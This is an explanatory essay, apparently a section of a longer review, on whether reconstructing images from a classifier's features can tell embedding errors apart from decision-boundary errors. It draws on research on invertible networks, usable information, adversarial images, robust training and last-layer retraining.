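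The pixel copier is an extreme case of the difference described in the previous section. Its embedding contains the information that identifies the object but doesn't arrange images by class, which a simple head needs in order to use that information.

### A trained classifier that loses nothing

Nobody would use a pixel copier, but Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a competent ImageNet classifier that also allows perfect reconstruction. Their network splits the numbers of the image into two halves, a and b, and passes them through a long series of blocks. Leaving aside a reshuffling step that is also reversible, each block computes

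a′ = b

b′ = a + F(b)

where F is an ordinary stack of convolutional layers. To undo the block, set b = a′ and then a = b′ − F(a′). F doesn't have to be invertible, because the inverse only recomputes it and subtracts the result. The photograph can therefore be recovered from the last convolutional layer by running the blocks backwards, without training a decoder.

One version of the network keeps 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the image contains, from the first block to the last. It then averages them over positions and applies a linear head. It misclassifies 26.7 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 24.7 per cent for a ResNet-50 of about the same size. A much larger version matches the ResNet-50.

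Jacobsen and colleagues ran the smaller version forwards and backwards on the whole validation set and measured the difference between each photograph and its reconstruction, relative to the size of the photograph. The average, which includes about 13,350 misclassified photographs, was 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to the computer's rounding error. Even if all the error came from the misclassified photographs, their average would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, far too small to see. With this network, reconstructions of correctly classified and misclassified photographs would therefore look equally faithful, whatever caused the mistakes.

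i-RevNet's exact inverse starts from the grid of features before the averaging step, at about the same depth as the layer used in *Perception Visualization*. Its design guarantees faithful reconstructions. Logits carry no such guarantee, because 1,000 numbers can't preserve every photograph exactly, so the faithful pictures that Teterwak and colleagues obtained from them showed something about what training had kept.

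Jacobsen and colleagues also measured arrangement. At each depth they averaged the features over positions and trained two simple classifiers on the result, one linear and one that copies the label of the nearest training example. Both became steadily more accurate with depth on 100 ImageNet classes, with a sharp rise over the last three layers, and the linear one finished slightly above 77 per cent. Every layer can be turned back into the photograph, so the later layers held no more information about it than the early ones. They only made the class easier for a simple rule to find. (The averaging complicates this a little, since averages taken at different depths may lose different things.)

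Classification also needed only a small part of the final feature space. Accuracy fell noticeably only when the researchers kept fewer than about 200 principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. A decoder can also use the other directions, so it could recover a ship's hull from parts of the embedding that barely affect the classification.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives this distinction a mathematical form, using the example of intercepted coded messages. In Shannon's information theory, the coded messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded ones, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them, but they are close to useless to anyone without that power.

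Their definition therefore includes the observer, represented by a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. A rule f takes an input x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains about Y after seeing X is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with having no input:

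I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Processing can never increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information. Decoding a message does this, as does encoding pixels into features from which a linear head can predict the class.

The single embedding entry from the previous section can be scored this way. Its values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for three cats and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for three dogs. Without the entry, a guess between cat and dog carries 1 bit of uncertainty. A rule of unlimited flexibility can use the entry to remove all of it, so the entry contains 1 bit of usable information for that rule. The best linear head, with its score converted to a probability, still leaves about 0.94 bits, so the entry contains only about 0.06 bits of usable information for that head.

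Pointwise V-information, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) applies, is a version for single examples. It compares the probability that the best rule assigns to the correct answer with and without the input, and it can be negative. The best linear head gives the dog at 0.2 a probability of only 0.37 of being a dog, which works out to −0.44 bits, so the head would have done better by ignoring the embedding and guessing. For the flexible rule, the same embedding provides one bit.

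In these terms, a reconstruction measures how much information about the photograph a decoder can use, while a classification error depends on how much information about the class a linear head can use. The two observers predict different things, so a high value for one doesn't guarantee a high value for the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about any representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form.

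Allakhverdov and colleagues, who rank encoders by how well a decoder rebuilds images from their features, call reconstruction quality "a direct measure of how much information the encoder's features preserve". That is fair if "information" means information about pixels that their decoder can use. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear predictors with squared error, where usable information equals the variance the predictor explains. But an encoder that simply copied the pixels would top such a ranking, even though it would be a terrible basis for a linear classifier.

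### Why a late layer is better evidence than pixels

Teterwak and colleagues could reasonably reply that a trained classifier doesn't just copy pixels. By the last layers, most photographs of a class must lie on the right side of the boundaries, or a linear head couldn't label three quarters of them correctly. The decoder learns from photographs arranged this way. If a ship's representation lay deep among those of dogs, nearly all the training examples around it would be dogs, and a decoder that responds smoothly to its input would produce something like a dog.

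The decoder seems to respond smoothly, since small changes to the logits produced small changes in the pictures. To draw a ship from an embedding that lies among those of dogs, it would have to use fine differences that it had few opportunities to learn. Recovering the true object from a late layer is therefore better evidence of a well-arranged embedding than recovering it from pixels.

It is hard to say how much better. The class structure of a late layer holds for most photographs, and the misclassified ones are the exceptions. If a linear head labels 75 per cent of photographs correctly, we know that the encoder has arranged those well, but not how it has arranged the other 25 per cent.

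Whether two embeddings are close also depends on which directions are compared. A decoder is sensitive to directions that change the picture, which can differ from those a head uses to separate the classes. A ship's embedding could be close to those of other ships in the directions that encode sea, sky and a long grey shape, but still lie among those of dogs in the directions that separate the classes. The reply makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Fitting a new head to the same embeddings would test it more directly.

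### What the decoder adds

The pictures also contain whatever the decoder has learned about photographs in general. Research on brain scans shows how misleading this can be. Researchers record a person's brain activity while the person looks at a photograph, translate the recording into an image model's features, and pass those features to a generator.

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues re-examined two methods that use a text-guided diffusion model as the generator. On the dataset that other researchers had developed these methods for, the reconstructions matched the content of the photographs, and one method also captured most of the layout. They then tried a dataset whose training and test images share no categories. The reconstructions still looked realistic but often had little to do with the originals. The methods turned even simple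 geometric shapes into realistic images. An older, simpler method remained faithful on both datasets.

They also shuffled the recordings, one small region of the brain at a time, to remove any link to the photographs. When they generated five pictures from the shuffled data and kept the best match, as one of the original studies had done, the results were still convincing. They suspect that recent realistic reconstructions come mainly from sorting the recording into a familiar category and inventing the rest.

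The same doubt applies to decoders for ImageNet classifiers, because the test and training photographs come from the same 1,000 classes. A decoder could infer the class and fill in a typical example. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity, describes how the output drifts towards such an example as the signal weakens. For misclassified photographs, however, this would usually make the picture less faithful. If the classifier labelled a ship "dog" and the decoder followed that label, it would fill in a typical dog, so this mechanism can't explain a faithful picture of the ship.

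It is harder to rule out that the decoder guesses the object from the scene. Suppose the logits preserve open water, a horizon and a grey patch, but nothing that identifies the patch as a hull. Most grey patches on open water in the training photographs were ships, so the decoder would draw a ship. The picture would look faithful even though the ship came from the decoder's training. Photographs of objects in unusual places would expose this, because a decoder that guessed from the scene would draw the usual object.

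Some evidence suggests that the robust ResNet-152's decoder can produce more than familiar scenes. Teterwak and colleagues used it to reconstruct handwritten digits and clothing from outside ImageNet, a test similar to the geometric shapes that the text-guided methods failed to reconstruct. The standard network's decoder did much worse on this test, so its faithful reconstructions of misclassified photographs deserve more suspicion.

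*Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that realism doesn't help in deciding which reconstructions to trust, because a strong generator produces realistic pictures whether they are genuine or spurious. It recommends an identification test, in which someone uses the reconstruction to pick the original out of a set of candidates. With 100 sufficiently similar candidates, it expects a success rate of about 90 per cent for genuine reconstructions and about 1 per cent for spurious ones. The candidates have to be similar because the category alone can be enough to choose among images from different categories, as *Seeing Without Seeing* notes. For the ship, the candidates should all show open water with different objects on it.

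### Similar breeds in small pictures

A viewer could miss a change from one dog breed to a similar one in Teterwak and colleagues' 64 by 64 pictures. These have about a twelfth as many pixels as the 224 by 224 images that ImageNet classifiers usually receive, and a dog's head that takes up a quarter of the width is only 16 pixels across.

The decoder built by Teterwak and colleagues shows such differences better than its predecessor. They say the older method's pictures make it hard to tell one kind of dog from another, which implies that theirs make it easier. But that comparison used photographs that all the classifiers had labelled correctly. For a misclassified dog, a viewer would have to judge whether the reconstruction looks more like the true breed or the predicted one, and most people couldn't do that even with the full-sized photograph.

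The small image size may also have affected the errors. Teterwak and colleagues write that they used 64 by 64 images as input because their generators produce images of that size. If the classifiers also worked from these small versions, some mistakes may have occurred because shrinking the images removed the detail that separates two classes. The encoder can't preserve detail it never received. In those cases, the reconstruction would closely match the small original, but neither the encoder nor the decision boundary would be to blame.

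### Pictures rebuilt from displaced features

A picture can also stay the same when the features it is reconstructed from change a great deal. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) took 64 ImageNet photographs, computed their features at different layers of VGG19 (an older convolutional network), and added random noise to the features. They then searched for an image whose features matched the noisy ones. They generated the image with an untrained network, which favours smooth pictures, to keep the search from producing speckle. Because this network was never trained on photographs, the results can't come from knowledge of other images.

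They measured displacement as correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original and the noisy features. A distance of 0 means the two are perfectly correlated, and 1 means they are uncorrelated. For each photograph, they looked for the largest displacement, which they call the representation size, from which the search still recovered the image almost exactly, to within a correlation distance of 0.1 in pixels.

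| Layer of VGG19 | Average representation size | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First block | 0.81 | 0.024 |
| Second block | 0.78 | 0.046 |
| Third block | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Fourth block | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Fifth block | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The figures are for the first convolutional layer in each block. A distance of 0.73 corresponds to noise about 3.6 times as large as the natural spread of the features, by the formula Onoo and colleagues used to set the noise. The photograph can still be recovered because these layers use many more numbers than are needed to describe it, so random errors largely cancel out. When the researchers applied the same procedure to noisy pixels, the size was only 0.32, so the smoothing alone can't explain the result.

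If features can move this far without changing the picture, an encoder could misplace a photograph by a smaller amount and push it over a decision boundary without any visible change. But the tolerance is much lower in the late layers, where the argument about misclassified images applies, and the embedding comes after those layers. The noise tolerated there, 0.11, is about half the natural spread, and the large standard deviation means that some photographs tolerated almost none.

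But a very small change can be enough to cross a decision boundary. Swapping the two highest scores of the beagle in the previous section corrected its label, yet it moves the logits by a correlation distance of only about 0.0004. The comparison is rough, because that example had only four scores and tolerances in logits may differ from those in VGG19's features. Still, it suggests that when the top scores are nearly tied, even a small tolerance is enough to make a faithful reconstruction uninformative.

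The result is less of a threat for confident errors. The noise was random, and nearly all random displacements lead to features that no real photograph would produce, so the search returns the closest match, which is usually the original. An encoder that confuses a ship with a dog would instead displace the ship's features towards those of real dogs, where the closest match might well be a dog. Onoo and colleagues did not test this kind of displacement.

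Searching for an image that reproduces the features has a more basic problem when the photograph was misclassified. The original photograph always reproduces its own features exactly, however badly the encoder has placed them, so a faithful picture is always among the best possible answers. The search can return a wrong object only if other images match about as well, if it stops early, or if its assumptions about natural images favour something else.

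Onoo and colleagues compared misclassified photographs with correctly classified ones. They took eight that VGG19 labelled correctly and eight whose true label was not among its top five answers, leaving out ambiguous images. The correctly classified photographs had larger representation sizes, especially in the later layers. With eight in each group, this is only a hint of a difference, but a plain comparison of reconstructions would miss it. Two photographs can both be reconstructed faithfully from undisturbed features even if only one can still be reconstructed after noise is added.

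Their account of representation also fits the distinction between information and arrangement. They hold that what a set of features represents depends on how they are read out. In one of their examples, a person sees a rope and reports a snake. The report misrepresents the rope, but another readout of the same brain activity might still recover it. Likewise, a ship's embedding can represent a ship when read by a decoder and a dog when read by the head.

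### Classifying the rebuilt images

Misclassified photographs did give different results in the test from the previous section, in which Teterwak and colleagues classified 500 rebuilt images. The robust network's rebuilt images were "classified identically as the ground truth" 54 per cent of the time if the original had been classified correctly and 35 per cent if it had not.

"Ground truth" is ambiguous for the misclassified group. It usually means the true label, but Teterwak and colleagues also use it for the original photograph. The second meaning, which the previous section used, is more likely here because they present the experiment as a test of stability and conclude that the robust model is "more stable". On that reading, 35 per cent of the rebuilt images received the same wrong label as their originals. If the phrase instead means the true label, 35 per cent were classified correctly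 when their originals were not, which would be good evidence that the pictures show the true object.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 500 photographs were misclassified. If a quarter were, the robust network's 19-point gap would be nearly four times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance.

On the second reading, there are two plausible explanations. Reconstructions of misclassified photographs may lose more of the features that the classifier uses, in which case they would be less faithful than they look and the two groups would not be rebuilt equally well. Or misclassified photographs may tend to lie so close to a boundary that any small inaccuracy in the reconstruction changes the label.

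Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, provide some support for the second explanation. They estimated how far images lie from the boundary, measured in pixels, with a method called DeepFool. It treats the classifier as if it were linear around the current image, which makes the distance to the boundary with another class easy to calculate:

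distance = |difference between the two scores| / ‖difference between their gradients‖

It takes the shortest such step and repeats until the label changes. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, misclassified images were on average much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. The same was true of a network trained on adversarial images and of another that classified handwritten digits. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that training pulls the boundary towards misclassified images because it penalises mistakes.

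It isn't clear how well this finding carries over to ImageNet. The networks were small and had only ten classes, and Mickisch and colleagues say that others should check the result on harder tasks and with more exact methods. DeepFool also looks for the direction in which the smallest change alters the label, whereas the inaccuracies in a reconstruction aren't designed to alter it. But those inaccuracies are large. A reconstruction that moves the players in a hockey scene changes the picture far more than DeepFool needs to, which may be why even correctly classified photographs kept their label only about half the time. Distance from the boundary probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

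Mickisch and colleagues also note that their networks were usually confident about both groups. A misclassified image can therefore be close to the boundary in pixels even when the network is confident in the wrong class. Selecting confident errors would otherwise strengthen the argument from faithful reconstructions, but it doesn't guarantee that the predicted label would stay the same after a small change to the image.

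The new labels could help separate the two explanations. A photograph just over the boundary should often flip to the class on the other side, which in many cases will be the true one. If the picture had lost important features, the new label could be almost anything. Teterwak and colleagues report only the rate of agreement, so we can't tell from their figures which of these happened.

### Agreement in features and in labels

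In *FeatInv*, Neukirch and colleagues scored their reconstructions on features as well as labels. They passed each reconstruction through the classifier and computed the cosine similarity between its features and those of the original image. The similarity is 1 if the two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. They also used the same diffusion model to generate images from each class name alone, and counted how often the classifiers recognised the class.

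| Classifier | Similarity, full grid | Same label, full grid | Similarity, averaged features | Same label, averaged features | Class recognised, name only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.09 | 22% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 0.18 | 18% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 0.14 | 23% | 72% |

A matching label proves little about a reconstruction, as the last column shows. For ResNet-50, images generated from only a class name received the label in the prompt more often than images reconstructed from the full grid of features received the classifier's original label. These are different kinds of match, so the comparison isn't exact. But a generator could score around 70 per cent by drawing a typical example of the class the classifier had chosen, without using anything else about the photograph. High feature similarity should be harder to achieve this way,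 although Neukirch and colleagues don't report it for the images generated from class names.

The head computes the label from the averaged features alone, so they must contain everything needed for the label in a form that a linear rule can use. Yet only about one in five images reconstructed from them kept that label. The decoder failed to convey information that a single linear layer can extract, partly because it had to spread one vector over a whole image and rely heavily on what the diffusion model had learned in training. A wrong object in a reconstruction, like those in *Perception Visualization*, can come from the same kind of failure, even when the embedding is sound.

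## Adversarial images as a check on the test

The reconstruction test can distinguish a flawed decision boundary from a flawed embedding only if the reconstruction changes when the embedding does. To check this, we need a case in which the embedding has definitely moved.

An adversarial attack starts from a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes the label without altering the head, so the embedding must have crossed a decision boundary. The unaltered photograph serves as a control because it shows the same scene and has the same recorded label, so a cluttered background affects the reconstructions of both images alike.

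### The fast gradient sign method

Teterwak and colleagues made their adversarial images with a method that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes one step:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the training loss, which is high when a classifier with weights θ gives the true label y a low probability. Its gradient shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

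Small changes are enough because they add up. If a linear classifier has n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts its score by εmn. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 inputs, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 the shift is about 12.3. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, and would typically shift the score by only about 0.1. An attack can therefore move an embedding much further than random pixel noise of the same size.

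The network can also make the resulting errors with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 87.15 per cent of images from a version of CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, and it gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6 per cent.

### Rebuilding the attacked photographs

Teterwak and colleagues attacked the robust and the standard ResNet-152 with ε = 0.1 and reconstructed each photograph before and after the attack. With the robust classifier, the reconstructions did not appear to lose much fidelity and looked about as good as those of ordinary misclassified images.

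The standard classifier gave a different result for some photographs. After the attack, the reconstruction of a fire engine had a different colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine. Teterwak and colleagues don't say that it looked like the class the network had predicted. The example shows that a reconstruction can change when the embedding moves, but it is weaker evidence that the reconstruction would look like the wrong class.

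They compared the pictures by eye, without a fidelity score or a count of changed objects. The attack was also fairly strong. A step of 0.1 is about 25 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 13 if they run from −1 to 1. Some of the lost fidelity could come from the disturbance, regardless of the label. Reconstructing the same photographs after replacing the gradient's signs with random ones would separate the effect of the disturbance from that of the wrong label.

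Teterwak and colleagues used only photographs on which attacks succeeded against both classifiers, which complicates the comparison between them. A robust classifier resists most attacks, so the photographs it misclassified under attack were probably already close to a decision boundary. A small shift in its logits may have been enough to change its answer, while the same attack may have shifted the standard classifier's logits much further. This isn't certain, because a robust network can also make errors with high confidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial images, its error rate on such images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, but its average confidence in the remaining errors was 81.4 per cent.

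The two-number example shows why moving an embedding a short distance might not visibly change the picture. Suppose a cat has the embedding (0.95, 0.1). With the original dog offset of 0.6, its cat score is 0.95 and its dog score is 0.7, so the classifier labels it correctly. An attack that moves the embedding to (0.8, 0.3) changes the label to "dog", but a decoder would still draw pointed ears and a short snout. The attacked cat has the same embedding as the first cat in that example, whose misclassification was a boundary error. An attack can therefore move an embedding without producing an embedding error, so the robust classifier's faithful pictures could mean either that the test correctly found no embedding error or that it missed one.

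### Moving an embedding into another class

A stricter check would use an image whose embedding lies well inside another class. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed how to make one. They took a source photograph I_s and a guide photograph I_g, usually of something quite different, and searched for an image I that minimises

‖φ(I) − φ(I_g)‖²

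where φ gives the network's numbers at a chosen layer. No pixel value in I could differ from the source by more than δ, which they usually set to 10 out of 255. A person sees the source photograph in the result and no trace of the guide.

They worked mainly with Caffenet, a close copy of AlexNet, and matched the 4,096 numbers just before its head. On average, the search removed 88 per cent of the distance between source and guide. In a test of 100 random pairs, the network gave the altered image the guide's label 95 times and never the source's, although the search had not used labels. In 71 per cent of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among embeddings of real photographs.

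These are embedding errors by the definition used here. The altered image's embedding lies among those of the guide's class and looks typical of them, so a decision rule that moved the image to another class would misclassify real photographs with nearby embeddings.

Sabour and colleagues then inverted the altered images with Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. Pictures rebuilt from lower layers looked more like the source, while those from higher layers looked like the guide. This is the clearest demonstration that feature inversion can show the wrong object when the embedding is wrong.

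Adversarial images are a demanding test of the encoder but an easy one for the decoder. If two images have nearly the same embedding, their logits are also nearly the same, and any decoder that responds smoothly to its input will produce nearly the same reconstruction for both. The experiment doesn't show how far an embedding must move before the reconstruction changes.

Ordinary attacks, which aim only to change the label, move the embedding less completely than matching does. Sabour and colleagues compared which entries of the embedding were active (not zero) before and after each kind of attack. Of the entries active in either embedding, 39 per cent were active in both after an ordinary attack, compared with 12 per cent after matching. Ordinary attacks, including the fast gradient method, also produced embeddings that fitted in less well with those of real photographs. But they still moved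 the embedding a long way. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that, in the last convolutional layer, many adversarial images lay unusually far from real images of their original class, and the great majority lay close to real images of the target class.

Inversion can miss such shifts in the embedding even in a standard classifier. In *FDA*, Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) attacked images with projected gradient descent, which repeats small fast-gradient steps within a fixed limit. When they inverted a late layer of Inception-V3, the picture from an attacked image looked remarkably like the one from the clean image. Yet three versions of this attack had moved the embedding by an average cosine distance of 0.41 to 0.51, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. In a standard ResNet-152, the averages were 0.37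 to 0.60.

Ganeshan and colleagues concluded that such attacks leave much of the original content in the deep features. They designed another attack that disrupts the features at every layer, and the inverted picture then no longer showed the original content. This attack moved the Inception-V3 embedding by an average of 0.55, only slightly further than before. How far an embedding moves is therefore a poor guide to what the picture will show, at least when the picture comes from an earlier layer.

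### Why robust classifiers invert better

Since the main reconstructions of ordinary errors come from a robust classifier, it matters why its pictures are so good. Robust training replaces the usual loss on a photograph with the worst loss that any small change δ can cause:

minimise over θ the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y)

The two explanations raised earlier were that robust networks hold more information about the photograph and that they make a search easier to steer.

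Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, provide good evidence for an easier search. They changed one photograph until its embedding matched that of a target photograph. With a standard ResNet-50, the image still looked almost the same as the original when the embeddings matched. This is the shortcut that Sabour and colleagues exploited. With a robust ResNet-50, the result looked like the target.

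A repeat of the search limited how far the image could move from its starting point. In the standard network, the search could still find an image whose embedding was close to the target's, but in the robust network it could not until the limit was much larger than the changes used in that network's training. Small changes to the image are therefore not enough to match the target's embedding in a robust network, and the search has to build the target's visible features.

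The same difference appears in CLIP, a model that places photographs and captions in one shared embedding space. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) adjusted a noisy grey image so that its embedding would point in the same direction as a photograph's. They note that adversarial attacks use the same kind of calculation. This produced what looked like noise with standard CLIP, but with robust CLIP it recovered subjects, colours and even small pieces of text from an embedding of only 640 numbers. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) also reports better reconstructions from robust text encoders.

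One training method that Croce and colleagues used helps separate the two explanations. It fine-tunes the encoder so that each photograph, even after an attack, keeps an embedding close to the one the original encoder gave the clean photograph. The embeddings of clean photographs should therefore hold much the same content before and after fine-tuning, yet the search produced noise before it and recognisable pictures after it. This suggests that fine-tuning made the search easier, though the two encoders' embeddings match only approximately.

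An easier search can't be the whole explanation, because Teterwak and colleagues' decoder doesn't search and still produced better images from robust logits. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) also trained a decoder, a simple one that mirrors the encoder's design, and got better reconstructions from a robust encoder than from standard ones.

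But a better picture from a trained decoder may only mean that the information is easier to decode. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* that robust training reduces the Fisher information a representation carries about the input, a measure of how strongly the representation responds to small changes in the input. Robust features could respond less to fine pixel patterns and still describe large shapes in a form that is easy to decode.

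A strong enough decoder can also produce good pictures from an encoder that had no robust training. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) describes a diffusion decoder whose pictures came very close to the original photographs, using embeddings from DINO, an encoder trained without labels. The comparison is loose because DINO isn't a classifier and its embeddings aren't logits, but it suggests that part of the gap between robust and standard classifiers comes from the decoder's limits.

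The evidence therefore supports the claim that robust encoders make the search easier for methods that search for an image, and make information easier to decode for methods that train a decoder. It doesn't establish that robust encoders retain more information in total.

### Ordinary errors in the standard classifier

The fire engine shows that the test can detect a moved embedding in the standard ResNet-152. But most of the argument rests on the robust ResNet-152, which supplied the main set of ordinary misclassified images and for which the attacked photographs produced no obvious change. The obvious way to test the robust classifier would be to use a matched image like those of Sabour and colleagues, but Engstrom and colleagues' results suggest that making one would visibly change the photograph.

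The supplementary pictures are more useful here than the main set because they include faithful reconstructions, from the standard classifier, of ordinary photographs it misclassified. The attack altered the fire engine for this same classifier, so these reconstructions count against the idea that its ordinary errors involve shifts as damaging as the one the attack caused.

A faithful reconstruction is stronger evidence against an embedding error the more often the decoder reveals a moved embedding, but Teterwak and colleagues give no rate. They say only that the standard classifier's reconstructions did not entirely keep their fidelity, which implies that some attacked photographs were still recognisable. Suppose the two kinds of error were equally common, and the reconstruction changed for 4 in 10 embedding errors but for no boundary errors. A faithful reconstruction would then reduce the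 probability of an embedding error from 50 to about 38 per cent. If the reconstruction never changed, as may be nearly true of the robust classifier, the probability would stay at 50 per cent.

The embedding may also shift differently in an ordinary error than in an attack. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that adversarial noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images, and they use this to explain how features can be largely invertible and still be easy to fool. A photograph of an oddly lit ship could have an embedding that is wrong in a way no attack would produce, and the decoder might be more or less sensitive to that error than to one caused by an attack.

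A graded version of Sabour and colleagues' method would measure this sensitivity more directly. An experimenter could take correctly classified photographs, move their embeddings in the standard ResNet-152 a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way towards another class, and ask people to name the object in each reconstruction. The results would show how far into another class an embedding can lie before its reconstruction stops showing the true object.

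## Keeping the embedding and refitting the decision rule

Anyone with access to a classifier can look for boundary errors without reconstructing images, by trying another decision rule on the same embeddings. The experimenter freezes the encoder and trains a new head on photographs that the encoder has not seen. The old and new heads then label a third set of photographs, and the experimenter counts how many errors the new head corrects and how many it introduces.

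### Counting the corrections

Suppose the third set has 1,000 photographs, of which the old head gets 200 wrong.

| | New head right | New head wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old head right | 775 | 25 |
| Old head wrong | 60 | 140 |

The refitted head corrects 60 of the 200 errors and introduces 25 new ones, so accuracy rises from 80 to 83.5 per cent. The most generous count treats all 60 corrected errors as boundary errors. Subtracting the 25 new errors lowers that count to 35. The 140 errors it did not correct may be embedding errors, though a head trained on more data might correct some of them.

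Some answers would change even without a real improvement, because two heads trained on different samples disagree about photographs near the boundary. If this explained all 85 changes in the table, about half would be corrections, with a standard deviation of 4.6. The actual number, 60, is nearly four standard deviations higher, so the improvement is probably real. Some of the 60 corrections are still likely due to chance, so the net figure is safer to use. Neither figure can establish the cause of any single error, since both describe the whole set.

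### Separate data and a simple head

If the experimenter fitted the new head to the test errors, nearly every error would look like a boundary error. An embedding from a ResNet-50 or ResNet-152 has 2,048 numbers, so a linear head can give any labels to as many as 2,049 embeddings, provided they are affinely independent. It could therefore match the labels of all 1,000 test photographs even if those labels were random.

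Separate data solves that problem, but a more flexible head creates another. A head with several layers can make up for what the encoder failed to do. In the earlier example, where cats and dogs alternate along a single embedding entry, a new head flexible enough to learn the alternation would cause a linear head's embedding errors to be counted as boundary errors. In the extreme case, the new head could be an entire ResNet on top of the pixel copier. If the new head is linear like the old one, the two differ only in their weights.

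### Misleading backgrounds

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, refitted heads that relied on the background. One dataset they used, Waterbirds, consists of cut-out birds pasted onto scenes of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. All but 240 of the 4,795 training images pair the bird with its usual background, so a network can do well in training by relying mainly on the background.

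They trained a ResNet-50 on these images in the ordinary way. They then fitted a new head on a different set of images, with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. This set had only about 500 images, far fewer than the 2,048 entries in the embedding, so they added a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. They also fitted the head ten times to different balanced samples and averaged the weights.

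Their main measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination the classifier handles worst. It rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. They also tried CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits that the network sorts into blond and not blond. Only 1 per cent of the training portraits show blond men. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent.

The encoder had evidently represented the birds all along. In another version of the experiment, the network never saw a mismatched background in training, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent. Without any change to the encoder or head, it reached 94 per cent when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

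They also found that the logits for a whole image were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and for the background alone. Suppose a waterbird raises the "waterbird" logit by 2 relative to the "landbird" logit, and a land background lowers it by 3. The total is −1, so the network predicts "landbird". A new head can shrink the background's contribution without any change to the encoder.

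Whether these were boundary errors by the definition used here depends on how common each combination is. Kirichenko and colleagues also give an average accuracy weighted by each group's share of the training data, and on Waterbirds this fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent. The old head would misclassify 19 of 1,000 images in that mix and the new one 58, a net increase of 39 errors.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the experiment and tested on images in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and on water. Accuracy rose from 91.17 to 93.53 per cent. So whether essentially the same repair appears to help or harm depends on which of the two sets of test images is used.

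### Why a new head helps

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, reported the puzzling result that worst-group accuracy improved even when the new head was trained on data as unbalanced as the original training set. This suggested that training in two stages itself helped, whatever the data.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested that idea on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. They kept the amount of data constant and varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the new head. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ordinary networks on the extra data used to train the new heads.

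A new head clearly beat ordinary training on the worst group only when it was fitted to better-balanced data, and it brought no real gain when the data were equally unbalanced. Hill and colleagues attribute most of the earlier improvement to comparisons with networks that a poor balancing method had weakened. On Waterbirds, the improvement arose because the earlier work had fitted the new head to images that were already better balanced.

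They also ruled out two other explanations. One involves neural collapse and is discussed below. The other is that training drives the new head towards the boundary with the widest gap between classes. But after ten times the usual number of training steps, the head had still not reached that boundary, and a group's gap was only weakly related to accuracy on that group.

Better balance doesn't require group labels. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) gives more weight to examples that the original model predicts poorly, many of which come from rare groups. Apart from an adjustment for class size, the weight is proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the model gave to the true class and γ sets the strength of the reweighting. With γ = 4, an image at p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one at p = 0.9.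 The weights are computed on the held-out data, so refitting doesn't use the test errors.

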